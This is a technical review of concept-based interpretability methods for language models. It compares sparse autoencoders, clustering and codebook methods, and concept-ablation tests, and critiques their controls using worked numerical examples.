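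Changing how an SAE is trained can separate some word senses that would otherwise share a feature. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports that an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 9B had a single feature for baked cookies and browser cookies. An SAE trained with an extra penalty on features that can be decomposed into others had one feature for the food and two for the web sense. The second SAE also separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also". These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such separation is.

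### From features to a prediction

An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the output. If an output score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, then replacing $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction splits the score into one contribution per feature (plus a constant and an error):

$$c_i = f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Suppose a classifier scores "sports news" with $w = (-1, 0.2)$. In "The match ended without a winner", the vector for "match" is $(-3, 2)$, so the score is 3.4. The game feature contributes $(-3) \times (-1) = 3$ and the subject feature contributes $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The word's sense therefore mattered much more than its role, which an ordinary saliency score would not show because it gives each word a single number. Researchers use the gradient in place of $w$ in a real model because the output isn't a weighted sum of an intermediate vector, so the contributions are approximate.

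The same arithmetic links features in different layers. Because each layer adds to a token's vector, an early feature directly contributes $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to a later feature with encoder weights $e_j$. Chaining these links gives a path from the input words through intermediate features to the output. The direct links leave out influence that passes through the attention and feed-forward networks in between, so a full account must also include it.

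*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which context determines which features matter. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final vector $h$ by a fixed list of weights for that token. "Bug" has one list, so its score doesn't show whether the model is predicting the word for an insect or for a software fault.

He and colleagues trained an SAE on these lists of weights instead of on contextual representations. It writes the list for token $v$ as

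$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

where $\mu$ is the average list, $z_{v,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this token's list, and $r_v$ is the error. The difference between the scores of two tokens $A$ and $B$ then splits into contributions

$$c_i = (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\,(h \cdot d_i)$$

The first factor is the same in every context, but the second depends on the sentence, so a word's score can come from different features in different sentences.

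For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The feature contributions added up to 20.43, with an error of −0.06, and the largest came from features for software defects. Part of the gap may be grammatical, because "a" can't come before "insect". A second comparison avoids this by scoring only "bug" in two contexts. Insect-related features contributed more in the insect context, and software-related features in the software context.

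To see whether this works for other words, He and colleagues predicted the senses of up to 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. They picked the eight features that best distinguished each sense in training sentences, then chose the sense whose features contributed most in each new sentence.

| Information used | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | R1-Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
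| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The model's full vector | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

A few features therefore carry most of the information about sense. This is a much better result than PS-Eval's, but the task was easier because He and colleagues used labelled sentences to choose the features. The method also explains a word the model might produce next, whereas LACOAT explains a word the model has read. Its reconstructions are sometimes poor. Across six models, 72% to 81% of the score differences had the right sign and an error below half their size.

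Several current open models already have trained SAEs. Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3.5-2B, among others, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models. He and colleagues released SAEs for the output weights of models including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Each SAE took 6 to 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. A developer using one of these models can start by looking up features, while VQLC and CLVQ-VAE need a new codebook for each task. Like LACOAT, SAEs require access to a model's internal vectors.

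### The comparison with VQLC

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* compares VQLC with SAEs from Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2, again measuring how much the model's confidence changes when a concept is removed. In the main results, which are for Qwen, removing a VQLC concept changed confidence by 0.444 on news, 0.296 on film reviews and 0.304 on toxic comments. Removing the top SAE feature changed it by 0.338, 0.058 and 0.093, respectively.

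For the SAE figures, the team grouped tokens by their strongest feature, averaged the model's vectors for each group, and removed the direction of that average rather than the feature itself. This makes the two methods comparable, since both remove a group average. But it also means that the SAE, like the other method, puts each token in only one group, and every feature except the strongest is ignored.

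The appendix reports a second test, in which the team switched off the features themselves and decoded the rest. The table gives the change in confidence for both tests.

| Model and texts | VQLC concept removed | Average for top feature removed | Top feature switched off | Top five switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
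| Qwen3.5-2B, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 3 4B, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 3 4B, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 3 4B, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

VQLC had a larger effect than the average for the top feature in all six settings, but switching off five features had a larger effect than VQLC in two of them. In one of these, toxic comments with Qwen, VQLC still changed the predicted label more often (57% of cases against 28%).

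Switching off one feature is a much smaller intervention than removing a group average. Suppose the first number in every vector is 10, and one feature adds 2 to the second number. If a text's vector and its group average are both (10, 2), removing the average leaves (0, 0), while removing the feature's direction leaves (10, 0). Removing the average will usually change the output more, even if the feature describes more precisely what the text has in common with others.

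A fairer test would match the interventions by size, for example by switching off features until the vector moves as far as it does when VQLC's concept is removed. It would also measure the SAE's reconstruction error separately, because the reconstruction is never exact and decoding can change the model's confidence even with every feature left on. The published description doesn't mention a correction for this.

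The two methods were also trained on different data. VQLC learned about 400 concepts from the texts of each task, while the SAEs learned their features from general text. A codebook trained on film reviews is likely to separate praise from criticism, which raises its score on the test. The team acknowledges that the methods organise information differently and calls the SAEs a complementary comparison, not a baseline.

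The paper also reports an "active rate" on news of 89% for VQLC and 37.5% for the top SAE features. It describes this as the share of test texts on which concepts are active. But every token has a strongest feature, so every text would have an active concept, and the rate is more likely the share of concepts that appear in the test texts. The SAE produced 1,834 groups and VQLC 399. With only 1,200 test texts, many of the SAE's groups would be absent because there are more of them.

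### The comparison with CLVQ-VAE

Garg and colleagues compared CLVQ-VAE with a cross-layer SAE, which predicts a higher layer from a lower one. They trained the SAE themselves, with 24,576 to 65,536 features depending on the model. For each text, they took the ten strongest features of the most salient word and removed all ten encoder directions from the sentence's vector. The table shows a classifier's accuracy after removal, so lower accuracy means a larger effect.

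| Texts | Method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | CLVQ-VAE | 5.9% | 53.1% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Film reviews | Cross-layer SAE | 43.6% | 46.6% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Toxic comments | CLVQ-VAE | 61.3% | 73.7% | 79.3% | 58.1% |
| Toxic comments | Cross-layer SAE | 91.7% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| News | CLVQ-VAE | 9.9% | 64.9% | 87.6% | 75.4% |
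| News | Cross-layer SAE | 32.8% | 33.4% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

CLVQ-VAE had the larger effect in 10 of the 12 settings. The exceptions are BERT on film reviews and on news, where the SAE's lead was more than 30 points. On the two decoders, removing the SAE's directions did almost nothing, and CLVQ-VAE's lead averaged 14.5 points. (The paper gives 15.8 percentage points, which is the average difference between relative drops.)

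The SAE has ten directions to CLVQ-VAE's one, but CLVQ-VAE's codes are averages and have the same advantage as VQLC's codes. Judging by the control with other codes, at most about 9 points of CLVQ-VAE's effect on Qwen2.5 were specific to the salient word's concept. A similar control for the SAE, using features from other words, would make the two methods easier to compare.

The choice of vector is another problem for the decoders. The features come from one word, but Garg and colleagues removed them from the average of all the tokens' vectors. A feature active on only one word in a 20-word sentence contributes a twentieth of its strength to that average. Information that all the tokens share, such as the sentiment of the sentence, keeps its full strength, and codes capture more of it.

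They also used encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, instead of decoder directions, which determine what the feature adds to the vector. They had little choice with the cross-layer SAE, because its decoder directions belong to the higher layer. Their single-layer SAE has decoder directions in the right layer, but they still used its encoder directions.

Garg and colleagues repeated the test on the decoders with a different SAE design, based on Llama Scope, which keeps 32 features per token. The effect was again close to zero in five of six settings, but on toxic comments with Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.9%. They suggest that the weak results reflect a broad limitation of SAEs, though the exception shows that SAE design matters at least sometimes.

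When language models rated the concepts as explanations, the cross-layer SAE averaged 1.80 out of 3, slightly below CLVQ-VAE's 1.89.

### Feature splitting

Garg and colleagues attribute the SAE's weak results to feature splitting, in which several features together represent what a person would call one concept. If praise is spread over 30 features, removing one leaves most of the representation of praise in place.

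If this explanation is right, removing more features should have a larger effect. In the VQLC comparison, switching off five features instead of one raised the change in Qwen's confidence on toxic comments from 0.103 to 0.327, which partly supports it. But for Garg and colleagues' decoders, removing one, five or ten features made hardly any difference. For BERT on news, removing one direction reduced accuracy to 30.7%, a slightly larger drop than removing ten did. Splitting may still matter for the decoders if a concept is spread over far more than ten features, but the choice of vector and direction could explain the results equally well.

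The sparsity penalty itself encourages some splitting. The four features in the "match" example have a loss of 0.5 per sentence. Four other features, each pointing at one sentence's vector, could also rebuild everything exactly. Only one would be active at a time, with an activation of $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, so the loss would be 0.36. Training would therefore favor a feature for "burning match as subject" over separate features for fire and subjects, and the SAE would have one group per token after all. This becomes impractical with many combinations, because ten senses and ten roles need 100 combined features but only 20 separate ones. An SAE with more features has room for more combinations, so adding features doesn't necessarily make each one represent a single property. The extra penalty in *MetaSAEs* is meant to counteract this.

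Splitting also matters less to researchers who define a feature by what it does. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* measures a feature's meaning by its effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. If five features favour plural verbs, a researcher can treat them as one group, whatever caused the split.

### Differences between random seeds

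Garg and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. This complicates explanations because a developer could get two accounts of the same prediction. For example, one SAE might attribute the prediction to a feature for software defects, while another might divide the same contribution between features for crashes and error reports.

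He and colleagues accept that features are units within one trained SAE, and that two SAEs can divide the same score differently. Their results suggest that the differences come partly from how features split. When they compared SAEs trained with different seeds and matched a feature in one with up to three in the other, the matches recovered a median of 83% to 90% of that feature's top tokens.

They also tested whether different SAEs find the same groups of tokens for a comparison such as "bug" against "insect". Of the tokens that two SAEs agreed on, a third SAE found 72% to 75%, compared with 43% to 49% for a simpler method that looked up the nearest tokens directly. The full groups overlapped less than these figures suggest, because the test only counts tokens on which two SAEs already agreed. These SAEs learned from output weights, so the results may not carry over to SAEs trained on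 words in context.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Component Analysis* that the problem is more basic, because SAEs lack a theory of how a model's vectors relate to human concepts. Without one, it isn't clear which set of features would be right. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of concepts given the text so far, and proposes recovering those log-probabilities instead. One condition is that the text almost completely determines the concepts. In a decoder, this condition often fails at an ambiguous word until later words settle its sense.

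Codebooks also depend on the random seed. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of VQLC's effect on confidence was at most 0.016 in the main comparisons with clustering. Different runs therefore find concepts with similar effects on confidence, but the concepts themselves may differ. The index that Sharma and colleagues used to compare clusters of code before and after edits could also measure how closely the groups from two seeds match.

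## Comparing the methods and what their tests prove

LACOAT, its successors and sparse autoencoders all organise a model's training vectors without using labels, then place new tokens among them. The table shows how each method does this and what its developers compared the results against when they removed a concept from a vector.

| Method | How it learns the space | Groups per token | How it links a group to a prediction | Comparison in the removal test |
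| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LACOAT | Ward clustering | One | Integrated gradients picks the tokens | Random vectors of the same length |
| CoCoA | K-means | One | Integrated gradients picks the tokens | No removal test |
| VQLC | Codebook that rebuilds the same layer | One | Explains the vector that determines the label | Concepts from LACOAT and k-means |
| CLVQ-VAE | Codebook that predicts a higher layer | One | Integrated gradients picks the word | Random directions and other active codes |
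| Sparse autoencoder | Features that add up to the vector | Several | Feature activations, or their contributions to an output score | Concepts from VQLC and CLVQ-VAE |

### Tokens that fit no group

Apart from sparse autoencoders, every method in the table assigns each token to exactly one group, even if the token is far from every group. Density-based clustering instead forms groups only where vectors lie close together and leaves the rest out as noise. For the numbers 0, 1, 5, 7 and 12, Ward clustering puts 12 with 5 and 7. A density-based rule that links numbers at most 2 apart gives {0, 1} and {5, 7} and leaves 12 on its own.

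In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered vectors from nine models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They clustered each layer separately, using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They first reduced each vector to 50 numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep close neighbours close, and then applied HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. HDBSCAN considers all linking distances instead of fixing one, and it keeps groups that are denser than their surroundings.

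Each token then gets a soft membership, a score between 0 and 1 for every group. The scores don't have to add up to 1, and the remainder represents noise or uncertainty. "Sick" might have a membership of 0.5 in a group of slang praise and 0.1 in a group about illness, with 0.4 unassigned. LACOAT's classifier can't leave a part unassigned because its probabilities always add up to 1. Rescaling the two memberships to add up to 1 would give 0.83 and 0.17, which makes the token look like a fairly clear case of slang praise.

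The median share of tokens that belonged to a group was 45%. It was about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones. LACOAT, CoCoA and the codebook methods would still have assigned the remaining tokens to groups.

This doesn't mean that 60% of last-layer explanations are wrong. HDBSCAN's settings required at least 50 tokens per group, so a coherent group of 30 would count as noise. UMAP also changes the distances between vectors, and a different map could change how many tokens fall into groups. More importantly, none of the nine models was a fine-tuned classifier. Fine-tuning pulls texts with the same label together, so the [CLS] vectors that LACOAT usually explains may form much denser groups. Still, the result is a good reason to let an explanation method leave a token without a group, and to measure how often that happens.

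Specht and colleagues also had a language model label the groups in two of the models:

| Model | Groups in all layers | Semantic | Syntactic | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,398 | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11,496 | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% |

The share of syntactic groups stays fairly high through the first half of Llama and the first two-thirds of Qwen. It then shrinks as groups that are both syntactic and semantic become more common. In BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found more grammatical groupings in the higher layers. The labels may explain part of this difference, because "syntactic" here includes punctuation, word fragments and position in the sentence.

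Specht and colleagues set out to compare models, not to explain predictions. They measured how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of tokens belongs together. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with fine-tuned versions of it, agreement dropped after layer 14 but stayed above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score makes the groupings look more similar than they are, because it treats two unassigned tokens as belonging together. Two unrelated groupings that each covered 45% of tokens would still score about 0.6. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model uses a group when it makes a prediction. Testing that requires an intervention.

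### Subtraction and projection

Most claims that LACOAT, VQLC and CLVQ-VAE are faithful rest on concept ablation. Yu and colleagues subtracted the whole concept vector $v$ from a text's vector $h$. The VQLC and CLVQ-VAE teams used orthogonal projection, which subtracts only the part of $h$ that lies along $v$, given by $(h \cdot v / \|v\|^2)\, v$.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and a classifier predicts "positive" whenever the second is above zero. The first number is about 10 for every text. One [CLS] token has the vector (10, 1), so the classifier labels it positive. Its text belongs to a group of positive texts whose average vector, the "positive" concept vector, is (10, 2).

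Subtracting $v$ from $h$ gives (0, −1). For projection, $h \cdot v = 102$ and $\|v\|^2 = 104$, so the part along $v$ is 102/104 × (10, 2), or about (9.81, 1.96). Removing it leaves (0.19, −0.96). Both methods make the second number negative, and the classifier switches to "negative".

The token hasn't become neutral, as one might expect after removing its positive content. It now looks like a negative text, because the concept vector was more positive than the token was. In general, let $h = (a, y)$ and $v = (b, m)$, with $a$ and $b$ above zero. After projection, the second number is

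$$\frac{b\,(b\,y - a\,m)}{b^2 + m^2}$$

A positive label therefore flips whenever $m/b$ is larger than $y/a$, that is, when the concept vector leans towards the class more than the text's vector does. With subtraction, the label flips whenever $m$ is larger than $y$.

The reversal under projection depends on the first number, which is the same for all the texts. Subtracting the average of all texts, (10, 0), before projecting turns the token into (0, 1) and the concept vector into (0, 2). Projection then leaves (0, 0), which contains no information about the label. Ethayarajh found that real vectors lie in a narrow cone, so they often share a large common part.

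### Accuracy below chance

On a balanced task with two classes, a classifier with no information about the label should be right about 50% of the time. In CLVQ-VAE's most striking result, removing a concept from RoBERTa's vectors for film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy to about 6%. Flipping each of its answers would make it right about 94% of the time, so the edited vectors must still encode the label very clearly, but with its sign reversed.

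That is better than the 88% the classifier reached before the edit, so the edit probably added information about the label. Integrated gradients selects the word that contributed most to RoBERTa's own prediction, and RoBERTa classifies about 96% of these reviews correctly. If the selected word's code reflects that prediction, then projecting it out effectively adds the prediction to the vector with the opposite sign.

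This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and the team hasn't tested it. It also fits the results on news articles, where accuracy fell to 9.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. It fits toxic comments less well, since accuracy there was still 61.3%. Subtracting the average of all texts before the projection would test the explanation. If it is right, accuracy on film reviews should end up near 50% instead of 6%.

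LACOAT's result differs because accuracy fell to near chance, not below it. Its concept vector is the average of a group that resembles the text. About half the members of such a group should lean towards their class less than the average does, and subtracting the average would flip their labels. The published flip rates, 44% for sentiment and 46% for toxicity, are close to this. Subtraction would have the same effect even if the group's members shared only a label, and 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters for sentiment consist almost entirely of texts with one label.

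The same reasoning fails for the inference task, where most of RoBERTa's clusters also match a label but subtraction flipped only 9% of predictions. Either the class directions are small compared with the output layer's other terms, or the classifier depends on something that the group averages don't capture.

The VQLC results for encoders show a similar pattern. If a model is nearly certain of its label and the edit leaves it with an even split, its confidence falls by about 0.50 with two classes and 0.75 with four. The table compares these values with the changes in confidence that *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports:

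| Model and texts | Fall to an even split | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 0.50 | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| RoBERTa, news | 0.75 | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 0.50 | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| BERT, news | 0.75 | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |

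All but one of the 18 results are within 0.04 of an even split. An average of 0.50 could also mean that half the texts reversed completely and the other half didn't change. Three quite different ways of forming groups give almost the same number, which suggests that the test mainly detects the class direction they all contain. The test can't rank the methods on these models. The differences on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 are more informative because the effects there are far from an even split.

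### What the controls rule out

Random vectors are a weak control because they have almost nothing in common with the text. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/768, or 0.13%, of a vector's squared length, while a concept vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the text accounts for 81%. With subtraction, matching the random vector's length to the concept vector's doesn't solve this, because the random vector still points in an unrelated direction.

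Projecting out a random direction lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by 5.9 points. Such a small edit should hardly matter unless the part of the vector that encodes the label is tiny compared with the rest. The reversal also requires a large shared part of this kind.

Removing another active code, as the CLVQ-VAE team did, is better because codes from the same codebook usually have the shared part in common. Whether it shows that the particular concept matters depends on which other code one removes. In the two-number example, the results of projection for the token (10, 1) are:

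| Vector removed | Remainder | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own group, (10, 2) | (0.19, −0.96) | Flips |
| Another positive group, (10, 3) | (0.55, −1.83) | Flips |
| A negative group, (10, −2) | (0.58, 2.88) | Stays positive |
| Average of all texts, (10, 0) | (0, 1) | Stays positive |

The token's own group passes the test against the negative group, but any other positive group would pass too. The test therefore shows that the method found the right class, but not whether it found the right concept within it. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, the sampling favoured codes far from the salient word's own code, many of which probably belong to the other class.

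A stricter control would compare the concept only with other concepts that have the same majority label and about the same cosine similarity to the text. For example, if RoBERTa labels a film review negative because of dull acting, one could remove a group about acting and then a negative group about special effects. If both edits change the output equally, the developer has no reason to prefer the explanation about acting.

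### A separate probe and the model's own output

The accuracy figures for CLVQ-VAE come from a separate probe on the layer-8 [CLS] vectors, not from RoBERTa's own output. RoBERTa passes those vectors through four more layers, where [CLS] can still collect information from the other words. The table compares the probe's accuracy before any concept is removed with the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the same datasets, as reported in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*.

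| Model and texts | Probe on layer 8 | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 96.0% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 95.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 93.7% |
| BERT, news | 74.6% | 94.9% |

On news, the probe makes more than five times as many errors as the full RoBERTa model. Much of the information the model uses to predict the label is therefore either not yet in [CLS] at layer 8 or not in a form this probe can use. Even if an edit destroys the probe's accuracy, the full model might still recover the label from the other tokens.

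Probes can also depend on features unrelated to the concept they are trained to detect. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this is likely even when the concept's own features would be enough for 100% accuracy. They studied methods that train a probe to detect a concept and then remove whatever features the probe used. The removal can leave part of the concept in place while destroying features that the task needs. CLVQ-VAE doesn't choose its concepts with a probe, so the proof doesn't apply directly. But the CLVQ-VAE team's probe may also depend on features that merely correlate with the label and that RoBERTa doesn't use.

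A simple solution for an encoder or a small decoder is to put the edited vector back into the model at layer 8, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the model's own output. LACOAT's and VQLC's tests already measure the model's output, but only after edits to the last layer.

### Choosing concepts by their effect

LACOAT and the codebook methods form groups first and then test whether they matter. HI-Concept takes a concept's effect on the output into account during training. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach with the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", a method based only on correlations might explain the negative label with a concept about weather. In the paper's illustration, removing the weather concept leaves the probability of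 a negative label at 90%, while removing a concept about directing lowers it to 60%.

HI-Concept splits the model at a layer. The part up to that layer turns a text $x$ into a vector, and the rest, $\psi$, turns the vector into label probabilities. HI-Concept learns ten directions and scores the vector on each one, setting low scores to zero. A small network $g$ learns to rebuild the vector from the list of scores, $p(x)$.

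As in earlier methods of this kind, training rewards $g$ for preserving the model's prediction, and it rewards concepts that are distinct from one another. HI-Concept adds two losses. One penalises $g$ for errors in the rebuilt vector, and the other is a causality loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{cau}} = -\sum_i \sum_x \Big|\, \psi\big(g(p_{-i}(x))\big) - \psi\big(g(p(x))\big) \Big|$$

Here $p_{-i}(x)$ is the same list with concept $i$ set to zero. The causality loss is lowest when removing concepts changes the output most.

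Zhao and colleagues compared HI-Concept with ConceptSHAP, an earlier method with a similar design but without these two losses. In the table, "match" is how often the rebuilt vector leads to the model's original prediction, and "effect" is the average change in match, in percentage points, after removing one concept.

| Model and texts | ConceptSHAP: match | ConceptSHAP: effect | HI-Concept: match | HI-Concept: effect |
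| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, film reviews | 95.8% | 0.06 | 93.0% | 8.99 |
| BERT, news | 93.5% | 4.44 | 99.9% | 10.54 |
| Llama 7B, film reviews | 18.8% | 1.60 | 87.9% | 28.69 |
| Llama 7B, news | 17.0% | 2.83 | 81.5% | 27.79 |

HI-Concept had the larger effect in every row. The results for BERT are a better comparison than those for Llama, where the gains look most impressive, because both methods reproduced most of BERT's predictions. ConceptSHAP's rebuilt vectors rarely led to Llama's own predictions, so ConceptSHAP's accuracy had little room to fall.

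HI-Concept is also trained to produce a large effect, and $g$ can do this without finding anything that the original model uses. Training requires the vector and the prediction to be right only when all the scores are present. For texts that normally have a high score on concept $i$, it doesn't restrict what $g$ outputs when that score is missing, so $g$ could learn to output a vector from the opposite class. Removing the concept's direction from the original vector, without using $g$, would show whether the effect is real.

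A small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept. If two concepts both encode praise, removing one may change nothing because the other remains. This probably happened in Zhao and colleagues' results, where ten directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, reproduced 96.7% of BERT's predictions on film reviews. Removing one direction changed this figure by only 0.02 points on average, although the ten together contained the information about the label.

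The basic idea still addresses a weakness of clustering by distance, which can separate horror films from comedies even if genre has no effect on the prediction. AI Singapore's short summary of the work, *HI-Concept*, gives an example of the practical benefit. BERT had classified a world news article as sports. ConceptSHAP's top concept highlighted phrases such as "as expected" and "on thursday", which don't explain the error. HI-Concept's top concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, which at least suggests how BERT could have confused the two topics.

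However, selecting concepts by their effect on the output doesn't solve the problem of the class direction. On a task with two labels, few concepts could have a larger effect than "positive" itself, which only repeats the prediction. A useful explanation needs a concept that affects the output and also differs from other concepts with the same label.

### Separating a word's facet from the label

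Testing whether a model uses a word's facet requires texts in which the facet and the label vary independently. The published examples for CLVQ-VAE mostly come from ordinary data, where the two tend to vary together. In the news model, for example, "Sydney" gets one code in a sports article about the Olympics and another in a business article about a company in trouble. The word refers to the same city in both, so the code seems to follow the article's topic, which is also its label.

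For a toxicity classifier and the word "trump", one could write many comments of four kinds:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb | My friend, spades trump hearts | You idiot, spades trump hearts |
| Surname | My friend, Trump spoke in Ohio | You idiot, Trump spoke in Ohio |

The insult comes first so that the test also works for decoders, which can't use later words. The first step is to see which group each "trump" goes to. Groups that follow the rows would reflect the facet, groups that follow the columns would reflect the label, and four separate groups would reflect both.

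The second step changes the facet while keeping the label fixed. Suppose each vector has three numbers, for the shared part, the label and the facet. If the average for toxic comments is (10, 2, 3) for the verb and (10, 2, −3) for the surname, subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 0, 6). The shared part and the label cancel out, which avoids the main problem with removing a group's average. Adding this difference to a new surname vector, (10, 1, −3), gives (10, 1, 3), which has the verb's facet value and the same toxicity value as before.

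One would make this change at a middle layer, run the rest of the model, and record the probability of a toxic label. Changing a word's vector in the last layer would not affect the label, because a sentence classifier computes it from the [CLS] vector alone. As a control, one could split the surname vectors at random into two halves, take the difference between their averages, and scale it to the length of the original change. A second control could use the difference between two senses of an unrelated word.

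If the classifier has learned to associate politicians' names with toxicity, changing the surname into the verb should lower the probability of a toxic label by more than either control does, in harmless comments as well as toxic ones. A drop no larger than the controls produce would be harder to interpret, because the model might not use the facet or might recover it from nearby words such as "spoke" and "Ohio". Repeating the test with those words' vectors changed as well would help distinguish these explanations.
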